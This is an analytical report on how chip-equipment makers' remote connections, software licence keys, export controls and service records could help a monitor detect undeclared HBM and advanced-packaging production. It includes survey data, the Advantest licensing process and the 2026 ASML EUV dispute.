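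Even less public detail is available about remote support from Besi, Hanmi and DISCO. Besi's bonders can pass data to a factory's computers, but that doesn't mean they pass it to Besi. A monitor would have to ask each company how many of its machines send data back to it, and how often.

Chip designers may become another source of production data. Abegglen promotes secureWISE as a way for them to monitor production at their contract packagers by viewing live process data and exchanging wafer maps. Swanson suggests that foundries could use it to check the quality of CoWoS work at outside packaging firms. A designer might then hold better production data than the maker of the bonder. This data would be most useful for detecting under-reporting at known plants, since a company that designed chips for a secret line would presumably help keep it secret.

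### Why chipmakers hold data back

Chipmakers limit remote connections mainly to protect trade secrets. A toolmaker usually sells to several competing chipmakers, and its engineers carry what they learn from one job to the next. So an HBM maker has good reason to keep its recipes from them, even if it trusts them not to leak anything deliberately.

SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026) summarises a talk by NY CREATES, a semiconductor research organisation in New York State. NY CREATES listed recipes, telemetry and yield models among a factory's most valuable data, and access by toolmakers and other suppliers among the greatest risks. Thieves can take over a supplier's account, suppliers often have more access than they need, and factories often cannot see what suppliers do once connected.

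In Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing*, Aftkhar Aslam of the data company yieldWerx says that wafer factories typically give little or no information to even the most powerful toolmakers, especially those that make deposition and etching machines. Aslam adds that advanced packaging is catching up with wafer factories in controlling access, because products made of several chips force more companies to share data. Packaging plants may therefore become better connected while also controlling access more strictly.

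Chipmakers also limit remote connections to guard against malware. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry virus stopped production at several TSMC factories. By TSMC's account, the virus arrived with a new machine and spread when staff connected that machine to the company's network. TSMC initially expected the outage to cost about 3% of its revenue for the quarter. The virus did not come through a remote diagnostics link, but the incident showed that one infected machine could disrupt several factories. Rajendiran, in an article that promotes secureWISE, describes a malware incident at a major factory, presumably this one, as a turning point for the industry.

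A chipmaker may also lack the right to release the data. A contract packager handles chips that belong to its customers, and the wafer maps and test results reveal how well the customers' designs work. Teradyne, which makes chip testers, even offers a system in which only the customer holds the encryption keys, so neither Teradyne nor the packaging firm can read the data. Bonders handle less revealing data than testers do, and a bond count would reveal little about a design. But a packager with strict confidentiality agreements might still need its customers' permission to send a monitor anything about their products.

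National laws also make it harder to send data abroad. China requires a security assessment before companies export "important data", and its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Regulators decide whether a bonder's logs count as important data. South Korea, home to two of the three HBM makers, restricts exports of technologies it considers vital, including some memory technology. Governments could agree to exempt monitoring data from these laws, but a toolmaker could not do so alone.

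Hutchinson's map of the secureWISE network shows that its hubs in China and Taiwan run on local premises, while the other six run on Amazon's cloud service. Data rules might explain this for China but are a less obvious explanation for Taiwan. The choice may instead reflect which cloud services were available when the company built the hubs. All the hubs are linked, so a local hub does not by itself keep data in the country.

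### What the industry's own survey found

*Trusted Access*, a survey by the industry association Global Semiconductor Alliance and Capgemini's Tracces business, quantifies these concerns but does not give its sample size. All its percentages fit a sample of just 15 people, nine from chipmakers and six from toolmakers, with 14 people answering some of the questions. A larger sample could produce the same percentages, but only by a considerable coincidence.

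| Difficulty with remote connections | Share of respondents | Apparent number |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data and intellectual property | 80% | 12 of 15 |
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10 of 15 |
| Resistance or delay from internal policies or compliance rules | 71% | 10 of 14 |
| Poor control over who has access | 50% | 7 of 14 |
| Gaps in audit and compliance | 50% | 7 of 14 |
| Performance and scale | 43% | 6 of 14 |

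With so few respondents, one changed answer moves a result by about seven percentage points. The sample is also skewed towards companies that have accepted remote connections. 57% described their current use as extensive and 43% as limited, so none had refused altogether. Resistance across the industry could therefore be greater than the survey suggests. Capgemini's *What industry leaders say about the future of remote connectivity* describes the respondents as coming from toolmakers, foundries and companies that design and make their own chips, but does not list contract packagers among them.

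In this small sample, two thirds of the toolmakers (apparently four of six) named high costs or an unclear return as a barrier, compared with one of nine chipmakers. Half of the toolmakers also reported internal resistance. Toolmakers may therefore be reluctant to collect data even where their customers would allow it. For a relatively cheap machine such as a bonder, the toolmaker may not think a permanent connection is worth paying for.

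### The case for connecting

Sellers of remote connections reply that refusing one does not keep a machine isolated, because somebody still has to bring in software updates and take out log files. Abegglen says the usual substitutes are USB drives, email attachments, and private connections that the factory's security staff may not know about. These can also carry viruses, and they leave fewer records. Rajendiran adds that isolated machines often go without security updates for long periods, and that a separate connection for each toolmaker gives attackers more ways in than a single supervised one.

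The TSMC outage supports part of this argument, since the infection came from a machine that staff had brought into the factory. But an attacker who broke into a shared network like secureWISE might be able to reach many factories, while an infection from a USB drive usually starts in one. Abegglen says that the service has operated for more than 20 years without a breach. That is a good record if it is complete, but the claim comes from the company that sells the service. SEMI's cybersecurity standards set some minimum requirements for machines but don't prescribe one kind of network.

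Refusing remote connections also means more time spent on support visits. Schwarz (2025), in *eProbe Support*, compares customers of PDF Solutions' own inspection machine. Those with secureWISE needed no more than a handful of software support visits in four years. One or more customers without it needed close to 20 in two years, each lasting one to two weeks. If the visits did not overlap, a support engineer was on site for about 20 to 40 of the 104 weeks. Schwarz does not give the number of machines in each group, so part of the difference may be due to one group having more machines. The inspection machine is also complicated and fairly new, and a mature bonder might need less support.

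Still, the comparison suggests that a secret packaging line would be harder to run without a remote connection. Its operator would have to let the toolmaker's engineers visit, train its own, or accept longer stoppages. Visits would leave travel and service records at the toolmaker, from which a monitor might learn as much about the site's existence as from a remote session. An operator with skilled technicians and plenty of spare parts could avoid both visits and remote sessions.

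Some large chipmakers have accepted the case for a single supervised connection. Abegglen says that Intel is standardising on secureWISE worldwide, and invites toolmakers that want remote access at Intel to get in touch. PDF Solutions' *Evolution of Cybersecurity For Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a summary of a talk by Intel's Wes Sparks, confirms that Intel uses the service for remote operations, but not how far the rollout has gone. Intel also packages chips, so its decision could bring makers of bonders onto the network. If a few HBM makers made the same decision, that could improve a monitor's coverage more than years of persuading individual toolmakers.

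### The "eyes and ears" claim

Chipmakers may also fear that a toolmaker will pass their data to a government. In November 2025 a Dutch book about ASML claimed that the company had offered to be the United States' "eyes and ears" in China. The US and Dutch governments had secretly agreed in 2023 to limit ASML's deliveries to China. The Japan Times (2024) reported that sales there surged anyway and that the Dutch government permitted more shipments.

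ASML rejected the claim in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), which calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading". The company also denied that it had knowingly broken any agreement with a government. A commentary in Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, criticised a news story released with the book as thinly sourced. That criticism concerned the supposed breach of the delivery agreement, so it doesn't settle whether ASML made the offer.

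The suspicion could lead chipmakers to disconnect their machines even if the claim is false. ASML monitors lithography machines around the clock, so a Chinese chipmaker can reasonably assume ASML could learn a lot about its customers' factories. Permissions and logs let the chipmaker control what data leaves the building, but not see what the toolmaker does with it afterwards or whether a government later demands a copy. secureWISE raises a similar concern because its owner, PDF Solutions, is an American company that US authorities could order to hand over records. Reports that toolmakers can disable machines remotely give cautious customers another reason to disconnect.

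It is unclear whether any Chinese chipmaker cut a connection because of the book. A worried customer could take smaller steps, such as ending automatic transfers and approving each session by hand. The toolmaker could still repair the machine, but a monitor would lose the steady data feed that makes an interruption meaningful.

Bonders may arouse less suspicion than lithography machines, which have been at the centre of the dispute over exports to China. That could change quickly if governments began using bonder data to look for AI chips. Collecting the data secretly would be especially risky, because one leak could persuade customers of every toolmaker to disconnect their machines, including customers with nothing to hide. An open agreement could list the few figures that leave the factory and entitle the chipmaker to a copy of every file. This should reassure honest chipmakers, but one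 that planned to cheat could still refuse, citing the danger of espionage.

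## Software licences and the contact they force between toolmaker and user

A chipmaker that refuses all remote connections may still have to contact the toolmaker to keep a machine's software running. Much industrial software needs a licence key, a code or file that unlocks the software or one of its features. When a key expires, the chipmaker has to request a new one. Staff can do this from an office computer and carry the new key to the machine, so even a factory with an air gap (no network link to the outside) can renew its keys.

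How much the toolmaker learns from this contact depends on the type of licence. The examples below come mostly from chip testers and factory software, and bonders and grinders may work differently.

### How a licence key works

Cimetrix sells software that toolmakers build into their machines to connect them to a factory's computers. The company issues a certificate with a unique number for each machine. Somebody enters this number on the Cimetrix website, along with the MAC address of the machine's computer (an identifier for its network card). The website then generates a licence file for that computer and emails it.

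The licence file lists the products that the computer may run. When the software runs, it checks that the address in the file matches the computer's own. If the two differ, the software gives a warning, keeps working for 30 days and then locks. Some files also have an expiry date, after which the software stops.

A factory that replaces a machine's computer, or just its network card, therefore has 30 days to get a new file. The request includes both the old address and the new one, so Cimetrix learns that the machine has a new computer. Cimetrix doesn't necessarily learn where the machine is or even who owns it, because its customer is usually the toolmaker.

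Other keys cover many machines. For these, the factory runs a licence server, a computer that gives each machine permission to use the software. This kind of licence also limits how many copies the server can give out.

These checks prevent casual copying but might not stop a determined user. Cimetrix's software relies on the addresses that the operating system reports, which the user can change on many computers. An expiry date depends on the computer's clock, which a user could set back, although some licensing software checks for this.

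### Permanent, expiring and metered licences

A permanent key works indefinitely on the computer it was made for, while an expiring key works until a set date. A usage-metered licence limits or charges for the amount of work, such as hours of operation or units produced.

| Type of licence | When the user has to contact the toolmaker | What the toolmaker learns | What silence could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
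| Permanent | At installation, and after replacing a computer or buying a feature | Somebody once installed the software | Almost anything |
| Expiring | At every renewal | Somebody still wants the software, on a particular computer and in a particular quantity | The machine is out of use, or somebody has bypassed the key |
| Usage-metered | At every usage report or purchase of more use | Roughly how much work the machine has done | The machine is idle, has usage left over, or somebody has bypassed the meter |

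A metered licence would be the most useful kind for a monitor. If a toolmaker sold licences in blocks of a million chip placements, Besi's thermocompression bonder would use up a block in 44 days at its listed maximum output of about 22,800 chips a day, or in 88 days at half that speed. The chipmaker could buy blocks on a website and carry the licence files to the machine, so the toolmaker could estimate production from its sales even if the machine had no network connection.

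The estimate would be an upper limit, since a chipmaker could buy blocks in advance and not use them. Chipmakers would probably dislike an arrangement that could stop production over a missing file. It is unclear whether any maker of bonders charges this way.

### How Advantest renews its tester licences

Advantest, a Japanese toolmaker, provides an unusually detailed example of expiring keys. It makes testers, which check whether chips work. Advantest's *FNP License Renewal* explains its older system to customers. They buy a licence once and own it permanently, but the keys expire every year on 31 March. To renew them, a customer goes through these steps in March:

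1. The customer signs in to a web portal and enters an entitlement ID, a code from the certificate that came with the purchase. This links the licences to the customer's account.
2. The portal lists the customer's licence servers. For each licence it shows the identity of the server, the product, the total quantity, the number active last year, the number still to renew and the expiry date.
3. If nothing has changed, the customer can renew all of a server's licences together. Otherwise, the customer can choose new quantities or move licences to another server. The portal gives a warning if the customer picks a different server or a higher quantity than last year.
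4. The portal generates the new licence files, and the customer downloads them or receives them by email.
5. Staff install the files on the licence server. They can carry them there on a USB drive if the server is offline.

Each spring, Advantest gets a list of which servers its customers still use and how many licences each one has. The list would help a monitor notice a factory that suddenly doubled its licences, or a server that was not on earlier lists.

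The number of licences on a server does not show how many testers a customer has or how many chips they test, and customers can renew licences for idle testers. The portal has a field for each server's location, which Advantest's representative can see, but the customer decides what to enter. A customer can also let a licence lapse and reactivate it a year or more later. A lapse could mean that a tester is in storage, has been scrapped or is running on altered software.

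The portal also does not firmly establish who the user is. Anyone with the full entitlement ID can add the licences to their own account, even if another company bought them. This is useful for leased testers, but a front company could use it to pass licences to a secret factory. Advantest warns customers to keep the ID private because a stranger who had it could take over the licences.

### What changes when the yearly renewal ends

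Advantest is moving customers to a newer licensing system, which its newest testers require. Perpetual licences from the old system become permanent ones that need no yearly renewal. Advantest's *Introducing the new License Platform for V93000 Tester* presents this as a way to save customers work. Contract licences still renew every year, but the renewal is automatic if the customer's licence server has an online connection to Advantest. If it doesn't, the customer transfers everything in a single file.

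The change removes the contact with offline customers that is most useful to a monitor. A customer with permanent licences could register a server once and then have no reason to contact Advantest for years. The server can run on the tester's own computer, without a network.

The old yearly renewals also helped keep the records accurate. Moving licences between servers tended to leave duplicates behind, and each renewal gave Advantest and its customers a chance to remove them. Without an expiry date, duplicates might last much longer.

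Moving a licence between servers can still require contact with the toolmaker. Advantest's *FlexNet Embedded licensing* describes a master database at the company that holds all customers' licences. When a customer removes a licence from one server, the database has to receive that change before another server can activate the licence. Customers used to have to file a service request and pay a fee to move a licence. They can now do it themselves at any hour, including from one site to another. Advantest still gets a record of the move, but its staff may never look at it.

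The newer system could also reveal more than the old one. Each tester contacts its licence server every 20 minutes. The server normally belongs to the customer, so Advantest doesn't see these messages. But Advantest runs some licence servers in the cloud, and if a factory used one, the messages would regularly show Advantest that the factory's testers were running.

Advantest also offers "device-specific" licences, which presumably allow a factory to test only a particular chip. The cloud servers' addresses contain a placeholder for the "Device Owner", so the company that designed the chip may hold the licence instead of the factory. A monitor could learn what a factory is testing from a licence like this, but not from an ordinary renewal. A secret factory would presumably avoid device-specific licences and choose permanent ones on its own server.

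### Whether this applies to bonders and grinders

Bonders and grinders might not use expiring licence keys. Much of a tester's value is in its software, and a factory may want to move expensive features from one tester to another as its products change. A bonder's software mostly serves one machine for as long as the machine lasts, so the bonder's maker has less reason to run a licensing system with yearly renewals and could include a permanent key in the price.

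Paid options are a more likely source of contact. Besi's bonder has optional wafer mapping and chip tracking, but it is unclear whether a licence key unlocks them or Besi installs them before delivery. If a customer bought these options after delivery, Besi would learn that the machine was still in use and that its owner was probably making something complicated. A toolmaker might also supply recipes that run only on a licensed machine, but HBM makers develop their own and would have little need for these.

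Tester licences could help with monitoring even if bonders have no useful licences. An undeclared packaging line would need to test its memory stacks before joining them to processors. If 80% of stacks are good and a processor needs eight, all eight untested stacks would be good only about 17% of the time. The line would waste most of its processors, which are expensive and probably scarce. However, Advantest's published example concerns the V93000, and testers for memory stacks may have different licences.

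### Second-hand machines and unregistered buyers

A licence can also bring a toolmaker into contact with the buyer of a used machine. ESI, an American maker of laser machines for the electronics industry, sells each machine with a software licence that the owner cannot freely transfer. ESI's *System Relocation & Transfer Policy* requires a used machine's buyer to submit a transfer agreement and usually pay a fee. ESI then registers the buyer as the machine's new user, provides one software update and makes the buyer eligible for support. Existing customers pay a reduced fee, and ESI may waive it for a buyer who commits to a year of paid service.

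ESI's policy depends on a contract, unlike Advantest's keys, which are a technical lock. ESI refuses support and upgrades to a buyer who doesn't register, but the policy does not mention stopping the machine. So a buyer with skilled technicians could ignore the policy and keep using the machine.

Such a buyer would be hard to find in ESI's records, because the machine would presumably stay registered to the seller. If the seller stopped asking for support, it could have sold the machine, stored it, scrapped it or had no problems with it. A monitor could ask the seller, but would first need a reason to choose that machine from all the others whose owners had stopped asking for support.

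Enquiries before a sale might help a monitor trace unregistered machines. ESI encourages buyers who are unsure of a machine's model, serial number or history to contact its support staff. If somebody asks about a serial number and nobody registers the machine afterwards, the monitor has a lead. A careful buyer could avoid this by asking through a broker or not asking at all.

Some unregistered buyers may also come forward when their machine breaks. ESI offers to help them comply with the policy where possible. But it gives no support or licences for obsolete machines, so the buyer of one that still works has no reason to register.

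Moves within a company are another weak point, because a company could take a machine from a declared factory to a secret one, keep its existing registration and not mention the move. ESI charges no fee when a company relocates a machine to another of its own sites or to an affiliate, including one abroad, which removes one reason to hide a move.

Makers of bonders and grinders may have different policies. SEMI's *Secondary Market*, a checklist for buyers of used chipmaking machines, includes questions about whether the machine needs a software licence, whether its maker requires registration and whether there are export issues. These requirements seem common enough to be worth checking for, but not universal. The possible answers include "unknown", so some buyers probably buy a machine without finding out.

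### Keys that need a government's permission

Renewing a key can also require an export licence, which is permission from a government. Since December 2024, US export rules have treated a licence key like the product it unlocks, so a company that needs an export licence to send a customer software or a machine also needs one to send the key. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made this change to section 734.19 of the export regulations in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

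The rule affects renewals most. Suppose a chipmaker buys a machine with a software key that must be renewed every year, and the sale needs no export licence. The US government later adds the chipmaker to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The toolmaker then needs an export licence to renew the key, even though the chipmaker has used the machine for years.

An export licence for the original sale normally covers the keys too, until it expires. It doesn't cover upgrades, and the government can exclude keys from it. Galbraith and Weinberg (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls On Software License Keys*, advise companies to check keys as well as software before sending them, and consider the change particularly significant for Russia and Belarus, because the United States restricts many more kinds of software there.

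An export licence application could help a monitor because it would show a government which customer wanted to keep using which product. But the rule can only affect keys that have not yet been sent. A customer with a permanent key needs no renewal, so a later restriction would not produce an application.

The rule also does not address keys that unlock dormant features in a machine that already works. The Bureau of Industry and Security handles those keys under separate policies that vary by type of product. The new provision might therefore not cover a paid option on a bonder, even though options are the most plausible use of keys on packaging machines.

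### Which packaging machines the rule reaches

US export rules apply to American products anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that they also apply to foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or software, and to some made with American technology. None of the seven main makers of bonders and thinning tools is American, so the licence keys for their machines fall under US rules only if the machines meet one of these conditions. It is unclear how many do. Applied Materials is American, so its hybrid bonding system is more likely to be covered.

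Even when US rules cover a machine, they may not require an export licence for it. The table shows how the 2024 rules treat exports to China. The rules treat the corresponding keys the same way.

| Product | Reasons for control | Export licence for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching machines that make deep holes for the vertical wiring in HBM | National security and regional stability | Yes |
| Etching machines that expose this wiring from the back of a thinned wafer | National security and regional stability | Yes |
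| Some software for designing packages with several chips | National security and regional stability | Yes |
| Some machines that process the back of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres | Anti-terrorism | Not usually |
| Some chip bonders | Anti-terrorism | Not usually |

A product controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons needs an export licence for just a few countries, and China is not among them. But if the customer is on the Entity List, even a lightly controlled product may need a licence.

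The rules are therefore much stricter on the vertical wiring than on thinning and bonding. This could still help a monitor, because Patel and colleagues describe a bottleneck in wiring equipment. It would not help against a secret line that received wafers with the wiring already in place.

It is also hard to tell whether the entries for bonders and thinning tools cover the machines that HBM makers use. One entry covers accurate bonders for "hybrid integrated circuits", an older term, unrelated to hybrid bonding, for modules that combine separate components on one base. Another covers machines that make several bonds in a single operation. A thermocompression bonder might fit because it joins thousands of contacts at once, but the entry's examples are older types of bonder. The entry for thin wafers excludes some polishing equipment, so it may be unclear whether it covers a combined grinder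 and polisher.

### The 2025 restrictions on chip-design software

Light controls can quickly become strict. In May 2025 the US government told the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed export licences to do business in China. Together they had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

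The restrictions lasted about five to six weeks. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, according to the company's announcement in Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. Synopsys (2025) announced the end of the restrictions on 2 July, while it was still working to restore its customers' access. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) dates Siemens' letter to 23 May. By 3 July Siemens had restored full access to the affected software and resumed sales and support. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) attributes the reversal to a trade deal in which the US and China agreed to ease restrictions.

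Siemens said in its statement that the affected software was in category 3D991. A key for one of the lightly controlled bonders would probably belong to the same category, because a machine's key is classified the same way as the matching software. If US rules covered the machines, the US government could therefore presumably restrict bonder keys by sending letters to a few companies, without first rewriting the control list.

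The companies' statements do not make clear whether software already installed in China stopped working. Customers whose keys were valid until later in the year may have noticed little. If yearly keys expire evenly throughout the year, only about a tenth would come up for renewal in any five or six weeks. Timing matters much more when keys share an expiry date. Advantest's older keys all expire on 31 March, so the 2025 restrictions would have missed them, but similar restrictions in March and April could have affected them all.

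Using keys as a sanction also makes them less useful for monitoring. A toolmaker that cannot renew a customer's key no longer receives the information that comes with a renewal. Other customers may respond by insisting on permanent keys or looking for suppliers that a foreign government cannot order to stop. An agreement could reduce this problem by guaranteeing renewals for declared machines, so that honest chipmakers would have less to fear from an expiring key. It would have to define narrowly when a toolmaker could refuse to renew a key, since withholding one can amount to disabling the machine.

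Chinese customers may soon have more domestic suppliers to choose from. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that China's largest makers of chip equipment are buying their way into this technology. Analysts attribute the toolmakers' interest mainly to US export controls, which limit access to the machines for making the smallest transistors and so make denser stacking more attractive. These toolmakers could also use expiring licence keys, but the renewals would go to companies in China, so a monitor would see them only if China agreed to share them.

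## Toolmakers' records of where each machine is

A customer with a permanent licence key may never contact the toolmaker about software again. But the toolmaker still knows where it delivered the machine and usually keeps a file under the machine's serial number. With enough of these files, a monitor could count the bonders and grinders in each country and look for any that have disappeared.

The best public test of toolmakers' location records comes from lithography. In 2026 a US official suggested that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China, and ASML responded by accounting for every such machine it had built. Packaging machines are smaller, cheaper and more numerous, and several companies make them, so a monitor could not expect such a complete account.

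### What the toolmaker files

The file normally starts with the delivery address and the machine's configuration (its model, optional parts and software). The toolmaker adds to it when it repairs the machine, supplies a part for it or moves it.

According to DISCO's *After-Sales Service*, the company keeps a complete maintenance chart for each of its grinders and saws, covering all work from installation onwards. DISCO says it needs the charts because its machines are highly customisable and each customer uses them differently. Its engineers also shut down, transport and reinstall machines for customers, within a factory or overseas, so the chart should show the new location.

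DISCO also uses serial numbers to tell customers about defects. On its *Customer Equipment Improvement Information (CSMDC)* web page, a customer enters two codes from the nameplate on the back of a machine and sees which repairs it needs. Customers with many machines can upload a spreadsheet listing up to 100. DISCO ranks defects as critical, serious or minor, and its staff contact customers individually about the first two. Repairs are free if a design or manufacturing fault could affect safety or production.

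A serious defect could therefore work as a rough census. DISCO would have to find the current user of every affected grinder, and honest users would have a good reason to reply. The monitor could then follow up on the machines for which DISCO got no reply. A secret user could ignore the notice and live with the fault, or look up the fault online and fix it without help. If DISCO logs these searches, a search about a machine listed as scrapped in its records would give the monitor a lead.

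Some entries in a toolmaker's file are better evidence of where a machine is than others. A delivery address may be years old. A service visit is much better evidence, because an engineer saw the machine there. An order for parts is weaker, since the parts may go to a central warehouse or a reseller. But if a customer orders grinding wheels for an address where DISCO has no grinder on file, the monitor should find out why.

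### How the records go out of date

Toolmakers' records of where a machine is are probably most accurate when the machine is new and its first owner still pays for service. They become less accurate as machines age and change owners.

Even the owners often don't have a good list of their machines. Moov (2024), an online marketplace for used chipmaking machines, says chipmakers have limited insight into what equipment they own across their factories and its condition. Moov was announcing software to solve this problem, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But it also offered to inspect customers' machines for free and record the make, model, location and condition of each, which few customers would need if their own lists were complete.

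Resale is the largest gap in toolmakers' records. A chipmaker may sell an old bonder to a broker, who sells it to another broker, who exports it. Each knows only the previous owner and the next one. The toolmaker may not learn of these sales unless the final buyer wants support or has to transfer the software licence. Moov describes the resale process as historically onerous and fragmented, and says resale values surged after the pandemic shortages. Higher prices give owners a reason to sell machines they might once have scrapped.

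Independent repair firms make toolmakers' records even less reliable, because a machine they maintain can run for years without a new entry in the toolmaker's file. Factory closures can be worse for the records, because the staff who knew where everything went find other jobs, and whoever winds up the business may sell the equipment in bulk.

Some owners sell their machines off in parts. Moov lists this as an option for idle machines, alongside selling them whole, scrapping them or transferring them to another factory. Once an owner has sold enough parts, there is no machine left to find, even though nobody has formally scrapped it.

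### The monitor's balance

A monitor could bring the files together in a simple balance:

missing machines = machines delivered − machines located − machines confirmed scrapped

The number of machines counted as missing depends on how old a record the monitor accepts as evidence of location. Suppose toolmakers have delivered 1,000 bonders. Inspectors or service engineers have seen 900 of them in the past year. Another 40 were last recorded three years ago, 30 have been proven scrapped, and the other 30 have no useful record. The monitor would count 30 bonders as missing if it accepted three-year-old records, or 70 if it required a sighting in the past year. It would need to fix the cut-off in advance, or a party could argue for whichever one made its own count look better.

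Proof of scrapping also needs a definition. A photograph of a wrecked machine and its nameplate is weak evidence, since an owner could move the nameplate from a working bonder to a broken one. Having the toolmaker take back the main parts, such as the bond heads, would be safer.

If the records don't show where a machine is, it could be in a secret factory, but it could also be in a warehouse, in a university laboratory or on a scrapheap.

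### The 2026 dispute over ASML

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Each costs from $200 million to more than $400 million, according to *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, a TechCrunch interview from May 2026. In 2019 the Dutch government, under US pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of one to China, and it has not permitted any since. Fouquet said ASML knew where all its EUV machines were. He said it tracked the ones customers were using, and that the rest had been taken apart and returned to the company.

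On 19 June, Bloomberg News reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned EUV machines may have reached China. ASML denied it the same day, saying it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The Dutch foreign ministry said it enforced its export rules very strictly.

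ASML also gave US officials a count. It said it knew the exact location of all 340 EUV machines it had produced, including 26 that were no longer in service, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, published in July. In the monitor's terms:

340 delivered − 314 located − 26 retired = 0 missing

The count was also more believable because only ASML can transport the machines, it monitors them online, and its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' factories. A thief would therefore have to move a machine without the only people who know how, and ASML should notice when it went offline. Each machine weighs 180 tons, has about 100,000 components and travels on several planes, according to Tom's Hardware, which considers it impossible to divert such a shipment without an international scandal.

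The US government has published nothing to support the claim. Officials declined to disclose evidence, saying it was too sensitive, and ASML said it had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. People briefed on the matter described the claim to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some believed components could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected the real issue was ASML's legal trade in older machines. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in late June to defend his country's export controls. On 2 July he said the Dutch government was not investigating the allegation at that time.

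No public evidence for or against seems to have emerged since then. The argument is now about the MATCH Act, a US bill introduced in April that would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the US would apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

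The bill would end the servicing of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type that China has been able to buy. More than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If ASML could no longer send them engineers, software updates or parts, it would stop adding to its records of them, and a few years later it might not be able to tell a monitor which ones had moved. ASML might also be unable to obey both the US and Chinese governments. IO+ notes that under Chinese decrees issued this year, a foreign firm that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions could face severe penalties.

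### What a complete ledger could not settle

Even if ASML's count is exactly right, it does not show that China has no EUV technology, because it covers whole machines and the more plausible suspicion concerns parts. ASML's denial was broader than its count, but it covered only what ASML itself had shipped. A supplier might have sold a component directly, or a customer might have passed one on. The words "specially designed" could also exclude parts that EUV machines share with older models.

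Retiring a machine subtracts one from the balance, but taking it apart leaves about 100,000 components. To rule out a leak, a monitor would need to know what happened to at least the important ones, such as the mirrors and the light source.

China may also have built a machine that was never in ASML's records. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) repeats Reuters' claim that the prototype used components from older ASML systems. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* adds that the project drew on used ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, often bought at auctions in China on platforms such as Alibaba's. If so, the used-machine market supplied a secret government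 project that even a complete list of EUV machines would not have revealed in advance.

The prototype had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government's target was 2028, but most industry experts consulted by The Economist thought a fully functional machine could take a decade. Fouquet doubts there has been much progress, arguing that nobody can reverse-engineer a machine without having one. ASML says former employees remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and that it has won some cases over stolen trade secrets. But it cannot control where they work, and delivery records don't track what they know.

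Chinese production of older types of lithography machine is further along. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China had started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV. Foreign toolmakers would have no records of these machines.

Finally, a monitor would have to trust the company that keeps the records. ASML had reasons to play down a loss, since DUV-related exports to China made up about a third of its revenue in 2025 and admitting one would have strengthened the case for cutting them off. It also had strong reasons to be truthful, because lying to US officials would be very dangerous for a company that depends on American technology, and a stolen EUV machine could help create a competitor. ASML's count is probably accurate, but it has not published a list that outsiders could check, so the public can only weigh its total against an unexplained suspicion.

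A monitor with access could at least establish where whole machines are. There are only a few hundred EUV machines, at a small number of companies, so inspectors could visit every one.

### How many packaging machines there are

There are more bonders than EUV machines, though public figures are patchy and don't measure the same thing. ASMPT (2025) reports that the number of its thermocompression bonders worldwide passed 500 in the first half of 2025. In July 2026 it announced that contract packagers had ordered more than 50 others, which mount large AI chips on the base of a package (Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026)). It has separately announced an order for 15 more chip-to-substrate bonders.

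The public figures for Hanmi are its production capacity and reported orders. Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge* reported in July 2024 that Hanmi could build 22 thermocompression bonders a month and planned to expand. In 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that the American memory maker Micron had ordered about 50 bonders. SK hynix's order of June 2026 was worth 44.2 billion won, or about 15 machines at an estimated 3 billion won each, according to TrendForce (2026). MarketPublishers, a seller of market research, puts total sales of HBM bonders in 2024 at 152, with an average price of about $1.2 million.

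Besi (2026) reports more than 150 cumulative orders for hybrid bonders from 18 customers by the end of 2025. One customer, a logic-chip maker, had 30 of the machines in six production lines. *Besi sees orders double on hybrid-bonding demand* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the number of customers had reached 20 by April 2026 and that new orders had exceeded their previous peak.

| Machines | Number | What the figure measures |
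|---|---|---|
| ASMPT thermocompression bonders | More than 500 by mid-2025 | Installed base |
| ASMPT bonders for contract packagers | More than 50 in July 2026 | Orders |
| Hanmi thermocompression bonders | 264 a year in 2024, with 420 planned | Production capacity |
| HBM thermocompression bonders, all makers | 152 in 2024 | Estimated sales |
| Besi hybrid bonders | More than 150 by the end of 2025 | Cumulative orders |

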